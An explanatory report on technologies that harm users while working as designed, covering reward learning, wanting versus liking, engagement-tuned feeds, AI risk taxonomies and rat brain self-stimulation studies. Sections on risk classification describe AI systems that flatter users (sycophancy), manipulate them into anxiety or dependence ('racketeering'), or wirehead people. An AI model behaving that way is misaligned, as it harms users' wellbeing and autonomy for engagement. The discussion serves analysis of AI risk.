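# Technologies that work as designed and weaken human motivation and self-preservation

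## How reward guides behaviour and how a technology can get around it

Some technologies harm their users while working as designed. A video service tuned to lengthen viewing sessions lengthens them, and a homework assistant produces correct homework. Either can pass every test its maker set and still leave its user less willing to eat, work or, at the extreme, stay alive. There may be no fault to repair in such cases, although people usually trace harm from a machine to a fault, a careless operator or bad intent, and the standard categories of AI risk are roughly the same. This kind of harm is possible because much of what drives an animal or a person to act responds to signs of a good outcome rather than to the outcome itself.

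*Motivation* here means the readiness to spend effort on a goal, not a feeling. Researchers measure it by what a person or animal will do or give up for the goal, such as pressing a lever, climbing a barrier, or spending money or hours. *Self-preservation* means the behaviour that keeps one alive and well, including eating, sleeping, seeking care, avoiding danger and not ending one's life.

Motivation and self-preservation often decline together, but either can decline without the other. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) stress how much ingenuity people with a drug addiction put into raising money, finding a seller and agreeing a price. Such people have plenty of motivation, nearly all of it directed at getting the drug, but may be skipping meals. Conversely, someone may stop applying for jobs but still eat and sleep normally. An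 experiment in which people give up sooner on a hard puzzle is therefore evidence about motivation, not self-preservation, and a claim that something "reduces motivation" is incomplete unless we know which activities the motivation is for.

### Reward as a stand-in

The word "reward" has several meanings, as *Putting desire on a budget*, a paper on dopamine and energy use, also notes. People use it for the food, for the pleasure of eating and for the signal in the brain. Here, a reward is an outcome that makes an animal more likely to repeat the action that led to it. The idea goes back to Edward Thorndike's experiments with cats in puzzle boxes, which *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) places among the foundations of learning research. The *reward system* is the set of brain circuits that make an animal more likely to repeat rewarded actions. Many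 of these circuits use the chemical messenger dopamine.

Animals need reward signals because they cannot learn directly from survival and reproduction. Offspring arrive months or years after the behaviour that produced them, and an animal killed by a mistake cannot learn from it. But an animal can detect sweetness, warmth or the nearness of a mate within seconds. For most of evolutionary history these went along with surviving and reproducing, so animals that sought them left more descendants. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* (Turchin and Denkenberger, 2018) describes pleasure as a reward function that evolutionary pressure created to get minds to eat, mate, survive and climb in status.

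A stand-in like this works only while it occurs together with the thing it stands for. Sweetness receptors respond to the sugar in ripe fruit, but also to sweeteners with no calories. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Obesity* links overeating to palatable food, which may exploit mechanisms that reinforced feeding when food was scarce. In these cases, the tongue, the brain and the food factory are all working as they should.

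Getting reward without its original function is not in itself harmful. Turchin and Denkenberger's examples include art, protected sex and parties, which few readers will want to give up. Any harm comes from what the new source of reward crowds out.

An artificial stimulus can also trigger a drive more strongly than the natural thing the drive evolved for. Biologists call this a *superstimulus* or "supernormal stimulus". Herring gull chicks, for example, peck at a red spot on the parent's bill, and the parent regurgitates food. In the classic experiment, from 1950, the Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck showed newly hatched chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered. The chicks responded most strongly to a long, thin red rod with three white rings near its tip, which looked very little like a gull. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed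 Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, tested a related species. The rod drew significantly more pecks than any of six other models, and those six did not differ significantly from one another.

The rod delivers no food. Ross-Smith suggests that adult gulls may not benefit from having bills as exciting as the rod, because pecking would use up the chicks' energy and chicks must also be able to turn from the bill to the meal. The worry about technology is a larger version of this problem, in which a signal holds an animal's attention and leads it to neglect what the signal was for.

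There are two reasons for caution in applying this idea to snacks and phones. First, nobody has settled why the rod works. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it was related to the angle from which a crouching chick first sees the bill, but Ross-Smith found little support for that. She found some evidence that chicks innately prefer thin, red, striped food, but could not rule out that the response is a useless by-product of the chick's nervous system. Second, an exaggerated signal can fail to draw a stronger response. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* describes a playback experiment in which researchers expected the begging calls of cuckoo chicks to make barn swallows feed their young more often, but male swallows fed them less. Calling a product a superstimulus is therefore a testable claim that it draws a stronger response than the natural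 thing does.

### Wanting and liking

An animal can be strongly drawn to something without strongly enjoying it. In the 1980s most neuroscientists assumed that the two went together, and they took dopamine to be the chemical of pleasure. Robinson and Berridge believed this too, until experiments on rats changed their minds.

Pleasure was difficult to measure separately from effort. The amount an animal eats doesn't measure pleasure alone, because eating also requires the animal to approach the food and choose to swallow. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* describes cases in which intake and pleasure diverge for this reason. Researchers can instead put a solution directly into a rat's mouth and watch its face. Rats, like human infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

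Drugs that block dopamine receptors did not change the lip-licking, which should have disappeared if dopamine caused pleasure. The researchers then used a toxin to destroy the dopamine connections. Rats that lost 98–99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and dorsal striatum, two regions deep in the forebrain, never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward, but they still showed the normal signs of enjoyment when a sweet solution reached their mouths. Their reactions could also change with learning, so they were not a fixed reflex: the same rats could learn to dislike a taste and would then gape at it. In the terms above, the rats had lost both motivation and self-preservation, while pleasure remained.

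When the researchers instead stimulated the dopamine system, rats pursued and ate more food without showing more signs of liking it. The facial measure of liking can show an increase, since morphine injected into the nucleus accumbens produces more positive reactions, according to *Food reward in the obese and after weight loss*.

Robinson and Berridge call the pull towards a thing *wanting* and the pleasure it gives *liking*. The brain circuits for liking differ in chemistry from those for wanting, and are also smaller and more easily disrupted. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* suggests that this difference in size and robustness may be one reason why intense pleasures are rarer than intense desires.

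An animal can want something even when it is unpleasant. In one experiment, researchers used light to stimulate a rat's amygdala, a region that feeds into the wanting circuits, whenever the rat met a rod that gave mild electric shocks. Ordinary rats avoid the rod after one or two touches. The stimulated rats touched it repeatedly and climbed over a barrier to reach it, although the shocks stayed unpleasant. The stimulation had increased their motivation to approach the rod and weakened their self-preservation.

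Studies of people point to the same conclusion, though with less control over causes. People with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave milkshakes normal ratings for liking even when they were apathetic about getting them. In contrast, up to 45% of patients on drugs that treat the disease by stimulating dopamine receptors may feel strong new urges, which in some become compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. In a ten-year study of heavy drinkers that Robinson and Berridge cite, those who developed an alcohol disorder reported wanting alcohol more over time, while their liking for it stayed high and stable.

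Robinson and Berridge are reviewing their own theory, and rival theories hold that addiction is driven mainly by relief from withdrawal or by habit. Some prominent addiction researchers still write as if less dopamine meant less pleasure. The evidence that wanting is separate from liking is stronger than the evidence for the theory of addiction built on it, because it comes from direct manipulation in animals. This separation is a problem for anyone who judges a product by how much people use it, because use measures wanting, and even someone who returns forty times a day may not enjoy it.

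### The learning rule

Animals have to learn which cues and actions lead to reward. One might think it enough for a cue and a reward to occur close together, but the psychologist Leon Kamin showed otherwise. He trained rats until they fully expected an outcome after one cue, then added a second cue alongside it. The rats learned nothing about the second cue, because the outcome no longer surprised them. Rescorla and Wagner turned this into an equation in 1972, and in the 1980s the computer scientists Sutton and Barto extended it from whole trials to successive moments:

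prediction error = reward + discounted value of the next state − value of the present state

*Dopamine and the Development of Executive Dysfunction in Autism Spectrum Disorders* gives the error as δ(t) = r(t) + γV(t+1) − V(t). A *state* is a situation the learner is in. Its value V is all the reward the learner expects from that point on, with later reward counting for less. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. After each step the learner adjusts the value of the present state by a fraction of the error, and that fraction is the *learning rate*.

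Take a rat, a light and a food tray. While the light is on, food worth 1 arrives, and nothing follows, so the next state has value 0. At first the rat expects nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first meal produces an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the value of the light rises by a tenth of that. At the second meal the error is 1 + 0 − 0.1 = 0.9, and so on:

| Meal | Value of the light before | Prediction error | Value of the light after |
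| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.19 | 0.81 | 0.271 |
| 10 | 0.613 | 0.387 | 0.651 |
| 50 | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.995 |

By the fiftieth meal the rat expects the food almost exactly and has almost nothing left to learn, but the light's value is now about 1, so the rat still has every reason to go to the tray. If the food then fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 and the light's value drops back to about 0.9. If a click always comes one step before the light, the click also gains value and becomes worth pursuing, even though no food ever arrives with it. With γ at 0.9, the click's value settles at 0.9 × 1 = 0.9.

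The rule became famous in neuroscience in 1997, when Schultz, Dayan and Montague reported that many dopamine neurons in macaques behave much as it predicts. Between 55 and 80% of the recorded neurons fired more at an unexpected reward, or at a cue for one, did not change at a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward failed to come. Later work tested causation in rats and found that stimulating dopamine neurons restored the learning that Kamin's procedure blocks. But dopamine neurons are a mixed population, some of their signals look more like motivation than prediction error, and dopamine also takes part in learning without reward. Dudhabhate and Costa think the field will either improve the framework substantially or drop it. The rule still describes learning from reward, even if dopamine proves to do several other things.

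It also shows two conditions under which the error never dies away. One is random reward. Suppose food follows the light on a random half of trials. The light's value then hovers around 0.5, so every trial produces an error of about +0.5 when the food comes and −0.5 when it doesn't. *Dopamine, uncertainty and TD learning* (Niv, Duff and Dayan, 2005) starts from the fact that random rewards produce persistent errors. Uncertainty also seems to strengthen wanting. Robinson and Berridge report that rats find a cue more attractive when a reward follows it half the time than when one always does.

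Suppose instead that a drug forces the error to 1 at every dose, whatever the animal expects. The value of the drug then rises by 0.1 each time, to 1 after ten doses and 2 after twenty, and the rule sets no limit on the increase. Some theorists have explained addiction this way. Dudhabhate and Costa mention the idea but note that it is much disputed.

### Three ways around reward

The most direct way is to stimulate the reward system itself. An electrode or a drug produces the reward signal without the meal or companion that would normally come with it. In a well-known example from the 1950s, rats pressed levers to send current into their own brains.

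A maker can also tune a product to hold attention without acting directly on the brain or knowing anything about dopamine. Software records minutes of use, clicks or return visits and keeps any change that increases them, including exaggerated signals or unpredictable timing if those have that effect. Because these measures track wanting, they can keep rising even if users like the product no more than before.

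A technology can also remove the need for effort, even when the reward is real and its signal is not exaggerated. Suppose a rat's food tray fills whether or not the rat presses a lever. Pressing and waiting bring the same food, but pressing is tiring, so a rat that stops pressing has learned its situation correctly. A person who lets an assistant write a letter is in a similar position and has made no mistake. But this comparison does not show whether the person will still be ready to try when the help is gone, or on tasks where it was never available.

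## Working as designed, compared with accident, misuse and misalignment

A system is *working as designed* when it does what its maker built and tuned it to do, with no component failing. Examples include an electrode that delivers its current, a feed that lengthens sessions and an assistant that writes a letter. But several people usually have aims for the same product, and it can succeed at one person's aim and fail at another's, so the phrase is not very informative until we say which aim we are judging the system by.

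### Whose design?

Suppose a video app has a recommender, software that picks what to show next. One component predicts how many minutes a particular person will watch a particular video, and its specification requires accurate predictions. The app as a whole has a measured target, such as minutes watched per day, and engineers keep any change that raises it. The company aims to make money, which it does by showing an advertisement every ten minutes. The user wants to watch one short cooking video tonight and be asleep by eleven.

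Suppose the component predicts that she will watch a series about disastrous restaurant kitchens for 50 minutes. The app plays it, she watches for 50 minutes as predicted, and she falls asleep at midnight. Her viewing time goes up, and the company sells five advertisements instead of one. An engineer would find no malfunction in the logs, even though the user did not achieve her aim.

The example is invented, and aims can also differ elsewhere. If the extra minutes come from children whose parents then delete the app, the app has met its target without achieving what the company wanted. Managers tend to discover a gap like that because it costs them money. They are much less likely to discover a gap between the company's aims and the user's, since the app records what she watched but not when she meant to go to bed.

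The user's aim is also the hardest to pin down. At 11.20 she would probably have said that she wanted the next episode. Here, her aim means what she would have stated before opening the app and would still endorse the next morning. This definition gives her plan more weight than what she wants while watching, which not everyone will accept.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

AI safety researchers have mostly divided AI risks into accidents and misuse, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described as the prevailing approach in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. In an *accident*, an AI system behaves in ways its makers and users did not intend, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and hits something. In *misuse*, someone uses an AI system to do harm on purpose, for example by faking a video of a politician. The harm to this user fits neither category, because the recommender did what its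 makers intended and nobody at the company set out to spoil anyone's sleep.

Researchers still often focus on two risks from AI, misuse and *misalignment*, which is an AI system's pursuit of aims that its developers or users did not intend. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) argues that future general AI agents could cause a catastrophe if they are misaligned, and that people could use them to cause one if they are aligned. The paper is about catastrophe, so it reasonably leaves out video apps. But someone who considered only these two risks would expect an aligned system used by well-meaning people to be safe.

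Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the European railways before the First World War to show what is left out when risks are divided into accidents and misuse. Because the railway schedules interlocked, a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, this helped to start the war and to widen it, though historians still debate how much the railways mattered. If the interpretation is right, the trains contributed to the war by running as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore recommend a *structural* perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the incentives and circumstances in which people act, and at how existing incentives affect the technology. *Structural risk* is the risk that comes from these incentives and circumstances, even if the technology behaves as intended and nobody means harm.

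Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish misuse, accident and structural risks by asking what would have happened if one person had behaved differently. Denying a malicious user access would have prevented the misuse, and a more careful engineer might have prevented the accident. Changing one person's behaviour leaves a structural risk roughly the same. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

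Whether the video app's harm is structural in this sense depends on competition. If the company could switch to a target its users would endorse without losing them, its decision alone would have prevented the harm, so the harm was not structural. If users would leave for a rival app with the old target, switching would change little except the company's revenue. Either could be true, probably depending on the product. The feed also acts on its user directly, whereas many of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's cases involve decision-makers under pressure, such as a nuclear state that is tempted to escalate because it fears losing its weapons.

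Clarke and Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, give the example of fossil fuels, which have changed the climate although they behave as intended and no single actor misused them. They regard structure mainly as a way of looking at any risk, and warn against using it to sort risks into structural and non-structural. It therefore makes little sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, unless we first define a category and accept that its boundaries will be vague.

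On this view, an accident can have structural causes too. Both papers discuss a fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, so better vision would not have prevented the death. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive car would look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

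Incentives are only part of the story, because it also matters what people knew. A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post gives a scale from law:

- *Intent*, where someone means to cause the harm.
- *Oblique intent*, where the harm is a known side effect.
- *Recklessness*, where someone knows there is a chance of harm.
- *Negligence*, where someone should have known there was a chance.
- *Accident*, where nobody could have been expected to know.

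A company can move up this scale without changing its code. If nobody had reason to suspect that the video app was making people lose sleep, the harm was an accident in this sense. If the company's researchers then report the lost sleep and its managers leave the app as it is, the harm becomes a known side effect.

### Sorting harms by who is accountable

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) classifies risks by whose actions led to them, whether those people acted as one, and whether they acted deliberately. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and taxonomy of AI risks, includes *TASRA* among its sources.

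Critch and Russell identify six types of risk using an approach borrowed from fault tree analysis, in which safety engineers divide the possibilities step by step until they have covered every case. The first type is *diffusion of responsibility*, where no single institution is mainly responsible for creating the technology. The other five types involve a responsible creator, and the effects may be *bigger than expected* or *worse than expected*, or may come from *willful indifference*, *criminal weaponization* or *state weaponization*. Critch and Russell accept that a classification can cover every case and still be useless, as it would be if it sorted AI disasters by whether the day of the month was a prime number. They think a classification is useful only if it helps people find new risks or helpful interventions.

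Critch and Russell illustrate the types with fictional stories, and a few come close to the harm this report covers. In one, a company releases a chatbot that helps people talk about stress. During a six-month trial, users report a large benefit and almost never regret using it. A free version then spreads until more than half of people aged 20 to 30 use it regularly. The bot often advises them to get some distance from whatever is stressing them. The trial had not recruited whole groups of friends, and friends take this advice more seriously when they all receive it. Many leave their jobs or colleges together. Critch and Russell call this a bigger-than-expected impact. The story is the closest of theirs to a loss of motivation, and the bot never malfunctions in it.

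In another story, an email assistant suggests replies and privately explains the reasons for them. Its makers program it to learn from positive feedback, which it receives whenever a user sends a suggested message. Users send more of its suggestions when the explanations make them nervous, for example by pointing out how the other person might take offence. Over several years, many users become anxious and distrustful. The makers never planned this, so the impact is worse than expected. Critch and Russell comment that frequent use of a technology does not mean that its users benefit from it.

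To illustrate willful indifference, Critch and Russell imagine a company called X-corp that relies on automated *A/B testing*, in which software tries different versions of a product on different users and keeps whichever scores better. The system learns to gain users by causing existing users to create problems for each other that only X-corp's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changing a profitable strategy. One of them arranges an outside audit, but the auditors cannot understand the testing system, and no regulation requires the company to make it intelligible. They find no fault, and X-corp continues to harm its users.

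The video app belongs with the email assistant until its managers know about the lost sleep and decide to ignore it, after which it belongs with X-corp. The two types differ in what the makers knew and cared about, so a product could change type on the day a manager reads a report. This distinction helps in deciding whom to hold to account, but is less useful for understanding the harm, because the user loses the same hour of sleep either way.

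Willful indifference is also a poor description when the makers care about harm. A conscientious company could build an excellent homework assistant, monitor pupils for signs of harm, and still find that some had stopped trying because the help had removed their reason to try. This outcome might be "worse than expected" at first, but not once the company had come to expect it.

### Google DeepMind's four areas

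*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, describes Google DeepMind's plan to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence. They group risks by the kind of remedy each calls for, and they do not claim that the groups cover every risk or never overlap.

| Area | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| Misuse | A user deliberately uses the AI system to cause harm, against the developer's intent |
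| Misalignment | The AI system knowingly causes harm, against the developer's intent |
| Mistakes | The AI system causes harm that the developer did not intend, without knowing that it would |
| Structural risks | Harm arises among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it |

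"Knowing" is meant broadly here. An AI system's behaviour counts as misaligned if it causes harm for reasons that are present in the system or its training and that the designers would not endorse. The system need not be able to state those reasons.

Three of the four definitions refer to what the developer intended. The video app did what its developer intended, so its harm can only be structural. Shah and colleagues also classify similar harms as structural. Their examples include AI-generated entertainment and social companions that distract people from more genuine pursuits and relationships, and AI systems that do so much of our work that they undermine our sense of achievement. They say such problems may or may not count as severe harm, and they leave structural risks out of the scope of their paper because these risks are complicated and unlikely to have a single technical solution.

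A technical paper can reasonably leave these problems to others, but the category depends on what the developer intended, which can change while everything else stays the same. Shah and colleagues classify *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user, as misalignment. They trace it to training, when human raters were more likely to approve of responses that matched their own views. In an experiment they describe, a model's assessment of an argument matched the user's stated view 80% of the time.

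Suppose a company discovers that users come back more often to a chatbot that agrees with them, and decides to keep it that way. The model and its replies haven't changed, but the designers now endorse the reason for those replies, so on this definition the model has stopped being misaligned. Shah and colleagues say that we can assess misalignment by examining the model alone, but in this case we would also have to ask the managers whether they endorse the reason for its replies.

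### Two routes to a similar outcome

In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger sort possible catastrophes by how powerful the AI is and whose agency is involved. They put two scenarios in widely separated categories, though both could leave people in much the same condition.

Turchin and Denkenberger list a "super-addictive drug" under "no agency", in a column for tool AI, meaning software that people use as an instrument and that has no goals of its own. They imagine AI-powered entertainment combined with brain modification, which might come close to wireheading (getting reward by acting directly on the brain's reward system). Widespread withdrawal from normal life would then lower life expectancy and fertility. They describe addiction to Facebook's AI-driven news feed as a mild current example but present little evidence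 for it. They mention their other example, young people in Japan who withdraw from society, only in passing.

The other is the "smile maximizer", which is listed under "wrongly aligned AI" at the level of an AI that has taken over the world. Its makers want it to increase human happiness and tell it to measure success by the number of smiles. In the usual version, it covers the universe with printed smiles and probably kills everyone. That outcome doesn't resemble addiction, but Turchin and Denkenberger also discuss less drastic failures of a benevolent AI. It might wirehead people, or give them effective instruments for brain stimulation to use on themselves. A person with such an instrument might lose interest in everything else, and the effect would be the same whether a company sold the instrument or a superintelligent AI gave it away.

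Turchin and Denkenberger separate the cases because prevention should be aimed at wherever the agency lies. If an AI acts on a badly specified goal, they blame AI safety researchers, or the company that did too little safety research. Their "no agency" category is less helpful for the drug, because somebody would have to make and sell it. The drug's makers might fit better in the column for people who "rationally" take risks, such as owners of large AI companies who put profit before safety. Still, they are right to separate the drug from wrongly aligned AI, because if the software has no goals, nobody can prevent the harm by correcting its goals.

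### Does doing the job better make the harm worse?

Asking whether the harm would get worse if the system did its job better can help separate systems that harm people by working from those that harm people by failing. This question does not come from any of the works above, and nobody has tested it beyond the examples here.

Shah and colleagues explain that mistakes come from a lack of capability or information, so making AI systems more capable is a major part of the remedy. One of their examples is an AI system that took a sarcastic remark seriously and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. A system that was better at recognising sarcasm would make this mistake less often. Harm of this kind falls as a system gets better at its job, whereas the video app does more harm as it gets better at its job, judged by minutes watched.

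The answer depends on how we state the job, so we should ask the question separately for each person's aim. The user would tend to lose more sleep if the app made better predictions, collected more minutes or earned more revenue, but less if it got better at helping her do what she had meant to do that evening. The answer is yes for the company's aim and no for hers, and the problem is this conflict. The table applies the question to four simplified cases.

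| System | Its job | Harm if it did the job better | Where the answer changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slot machine | Keep people playing and paying, at set odds | More | Between the owner and the player |
| Feed trained on watch time | Increase minutes watched | More | Between the company and the user |
| Chatbot whose safeguards weaken in long conversations | Respond safely to a user in danger | Less | Nowhere |
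| AI told to make people happy and scored on smiles | Produce more smiles | More | Between the score and what its makers meant |

The slot machine is the clearest case of harm from a technology that works as designed, since a jammed machine takes no money. A chatbot whose safeguards weaken in long conversations has an ordinary failure, which better engineering would help fix. But if its makers have also tuned it to keep people talking, then the better it does this, the more conversations will reach the length at which the safeguards weaken. We would have to ask separately whether each function is working as designed.

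The AI that produces smiles is misaligned in Shah and colleagues' sense. Its makers would want to correct it as soon as they saw what it was doing, whereas the makers of the watch-time feed might be delighted with it.

A homework assistant is harder to classify. It is designed to produce correct answers, which is what the pupil wants. If better answers make the pupil try less, the assistant still serves the company's aim and the pupil's immediate aim of finishing the homework, but not the pupil's longer-term aim of learning something.

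The question is not enough by itself, because improving a system can also make misuse and accidents worse. A chatbot that was better at chemistry might be more useful to a poisoner, and a faster car has worse crashes. To conclude that a system harms people by working as designed, we must also check that nobody is using it to do harm on purpose and that neither the system nor its operator has failed. The question also doesn't measure the size of the harm, and whether an improvement helps or harms may depend on how large it is. A slightly better recommender might save the user ten minutes of searching, while a much better one might keep her awake for an extra hour.

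### Is this only misalignment at a higher level?

Someone familiar with AI safety may object that we don't need a new category, because the misalignment is simply between the company and its users. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Misalignment is a system's pursuit of aims that the people it is meant to serve did not intend.
2. A company and its software together form a system that is meant to serve its users.
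3. The company pursues minutes and revenue, which its users did not intend.
4. So the company is misaligned with its users, much as an AI system can be misaligned with its developer.
5. Researchers already study misalignment, so we should leave the problem to them.

Much of this objection is right. Critch and Russell explain that "user/agent value alignment", and more recently "AI alignment", refer to the problem of making one AI system serve one user's interests. By that standard, a feed that deprives its user of sleep is misaligned, whatever its developer thinks of it. Shah and colleagues' definition refers to the developer's intent, so by their standard the feed is not misaligned. The broader definition given earlier covers aims that developers *or* users did not intend, which supports the objection.

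Critch and Russell also describe how such misalignment could weaken people. A system whose learning objective increases with user engagement might learn "racketeering", their term for creating new problems for the user that increase the user's reliance on the system. It could do this by debilitating the user. They do not report a case of this happening.

The second premise is weaker. Developers build an AI system to carry out their wishes, and they can usually inspect it, retrain it or switch it off. Users have no such control over a company, and often all they can do is leave. They also do not always think the company is there to serve them. Most gamblers, for example, know that a casino keeps a share of the money. Companies arguably *ought* to serve their users' interests, but this is a moral or legal claim that needs its own defence, because it does not follow from the meaning of "misalignment".

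The conclusion also does not follow, because alignment techniques that make a system follow its developer's target more faithfully would make the video app pursue viewing minutes more faithfully. Shah and colleagues do say their work could help with structural risks. If developers learn to align models to arbitrary targets, governments could regulate models by vaguer standards than they can now. But someone would still have to choose a target other than minutes and make the company adopt it.

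Some alignment researchers start from the user. In an *assistance game*, the AI system's objective is to serve a person's preferences, but it is uncertain about them and has to learn them from the person's behaviour. Critch and Russell think this helps to some degree against racketeering, because making a user dependent is a poor way to serve her, but they note that the simplest assistance games do not account for the possibility that the technology changes the user's preferences. A system that learns from how much she uses it might also misjudge what would serve her, because use measures wanting rather than liking.

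Some cases also involve no conflict between company and user. The pupil asked for homework answers and received them, and an AI that did exactly what its user intended could still leave the user less willing to act. The objector could say that the pupil's wish to finish is misaligned with the pupil's wish to learn. But "misalignment" would then cover every conflict between what people want now and what they want later, including conflicts about diet, and AI researchers have no particular expertise in such conflicts.

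So it is fair to call the feed misaligned with its user. But alignment researchers cannot fix this alone, because the company chose what the feed optimizes for and profits from it.

### Blame, remedies and better engineering

People disagree about these labels partly because each seems to assign blame. In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, Krueger (2023) objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only options for risks to human survival, most of which he considers structural, like climate change. He also complained that "accident" absolves the people who develop and deploy a technology, although they should have known better and some of them almost certainly did. He thought "misuse" was wrong too, because it suggests that they set out to do harm. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, he wrote, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some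 risk to it for a large personal benefit.

Rohin Shah, who was later first author on the Google DeepMind paper, replied that "accident" often assigns blame when applied to a product. People call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. To Shah, "structural" sounded more like a way of saying that no specific person or organisation was at fault. Krueger conceded that this was a good point, but still worried that talk of accidents would lead people to think that developers just need to be more careful, when incentives are pushing them to be less careful.

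Steven Byrnes, another commenter, wanted to distinguish AI systems that do what their designers intended from those that do things their designers never wanted. He agreed that the first kind can cause harm without being misused. If two countries' AI systems fought a war and humanity died in the crossfire, both might have been doing what their designers intended. Krueger answered that intentions are incomplete specifications, and that nobody would say the designers had intended humanity's death. The video app's makers likewise intended the extra minutes and may never have thought about the user's bedtime. Krueger's remark elsewhere in the discussion that "A known side-effect is not an accident" seems right if they learned that the app was keeping users up and carried on.

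Shah's worry about the word "structural" also applies here. Two years after this exchange, he and his colleagues listed AI companions and entertainment among structural risks, which they described as much harder for an AI developer to address. That is true of a harm that would continue if any one developer stopped causing it, but not of a harm that one developer could end by choosing a different target. Calling both kinds of harm structural may excuse a company that could have acted alone.

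How we label a harm also affects whom we ask to act. Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that people who worry about misuse look to restrictions and punishment, while people who worry about accidents look to more competent engineers and more reliable systems. From a structural perspective, they recommend collective norms and institutions, and involving social scientists and historians. When a product harms people by working as designed, the first person to approach is whoever chose its target, usually someone in the company. If the company would lose its users to rivals by changing the target, a regulator who can bind all the companies may have to act, or a court, if the law can treat the design itself as a defect.

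Whether better engineering helps depends on what the engineers are trying to improve. Making the recommender's predictions more accurate will probably make the harm worse, and so will preventing it from crashing at night. But engineers can also measure the product's effect on people separately from how much they use it. In Critch and Russell's story about the email assistant, the makers end up wishing they had asked users "how are you feeling about your email today?", which would have been easy to do. The makers of the video app could likewise ask some of their users each morning when they had meant to go to sleep, and compare the answers with the time they stopped watching.

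## Direct stimulation of the brain's reward system

Researchers learned by accident that an animal will work for an electric current in its own brain, with no other reward. In the early 1950s James Olds, a psychologist with little experience of anatomy, was learning to implant electrodes in rats at McGill University. He aimed for the midbrain, but his first electrode ended up well forward of it, as Norgren recounts in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain* (2015). Olds let the rat wander on a table top and switched the current on from time to time. If he did this whenever the rat was in one corner, it kept going back there, and when he chose a different spot, the rat came to prefer that one.

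Experiments with electrodes, and later with drugs, come closest to measuring how much an animal will give up for the reward signal alone. The results vary more than popular accounts suggest, and they depend heavily on where the electrode is, what else the animal can do, and which animal is tested.

### What the rats did for the current

Olds moved his tests to a box with a lever, built by his colleague Peter Milner. Olds and Milner (1954) reported the results in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, named for a region near the middle of the forebrain. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, each rat was tested on two consecutive days, with three hours in which pressing the lever sent current into its brain, followed by 30 minutes in which pressing did nothing. The researchers divided the time into 30-second intervals and counted those with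 at least one press. If a rat pressed more when the current was on, they took the site to be rewarding, and if it pressed less, punishing. At many other sites the current made no difference.

In later experiments described in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958), rats that received no current pressed the pedal about 25 times in the first hour, because it was next to the only opening in the box, and no more than about five times an hour after that. Rats with a rewarding electrode pressed at least 200 times in the first hour. Electrodes in one part of the midbrain produced rates of up to 7,000 an hour. To get something like a random sample of sites, Olds tried 76 electrodes in the midbrain and forebrain. Rats sought the current at 36 of them, avoided it at 11 and were indifferent at the other 29.

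Rapid pressing in a small box could be a kind of tic, so Olds also made rats run a maze to reach the pedal. Their first run of the day took over 100 seconds on average on the first day, and about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. The rats had not yet received any current that day when they made these runs, so they were running for something they remembered.

Another experiment tested how much pain rats would accept for brain stimulation. A rat could stimulate itself three times at one lever, then had to cross an electrified grid to get three more stimulations at another, and so on back and forth as the shocks to its feet grew stronger. Well-fed rats seeking stimulation tolerated far more painful shocks than rats seeking food after 24 hours without it. In some cases, the drive for stimulation seemed at least twice as strong as hunger.

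Olds found places in the brain where the current both rewarded a rat and made it hungrier. With an electrode at one point in the forebrain, a rat ate almost 50% more under stimulation and stimulated itself more than 1,000 times an hour. This conflicted with how psychologists had mostly thought of reward, as relief from a drive, so that food rewards a hungry animal because it stops the hunger. The result is easier to explain if the current increased what Robinson and Berridge later called wanting, although Olds considered that it might have activated neighbouring areas with different functions.

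### Did they starve?

Turchin and Denkenberger point out that Olds and Milner's experiment did not measure starvation and that the researchers killed the rats to examine their brains. They do so in a later section of their paper, withdrawing a common claim repeated in their introduction, that the rats pressed the lever until they died of exhaustion or hunger. The schedule alone makes that claim implausible, since the rats spent three and a half hours a day in the box and had plenty of time left to eat.

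In later, longer sessions, the outcome depended on the electrode's position. One rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Olds found no sign that such rats ever had enough. Rats with electrodes further forward did slow down. One with an electrode in the septal area pressed about 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session, but only about 1,000 times in 24 hours when it had access all day. The 1954 paper names the septal area in its title, so the legend has become associated with a part of the brain where rats do seem to get enough stimulation.

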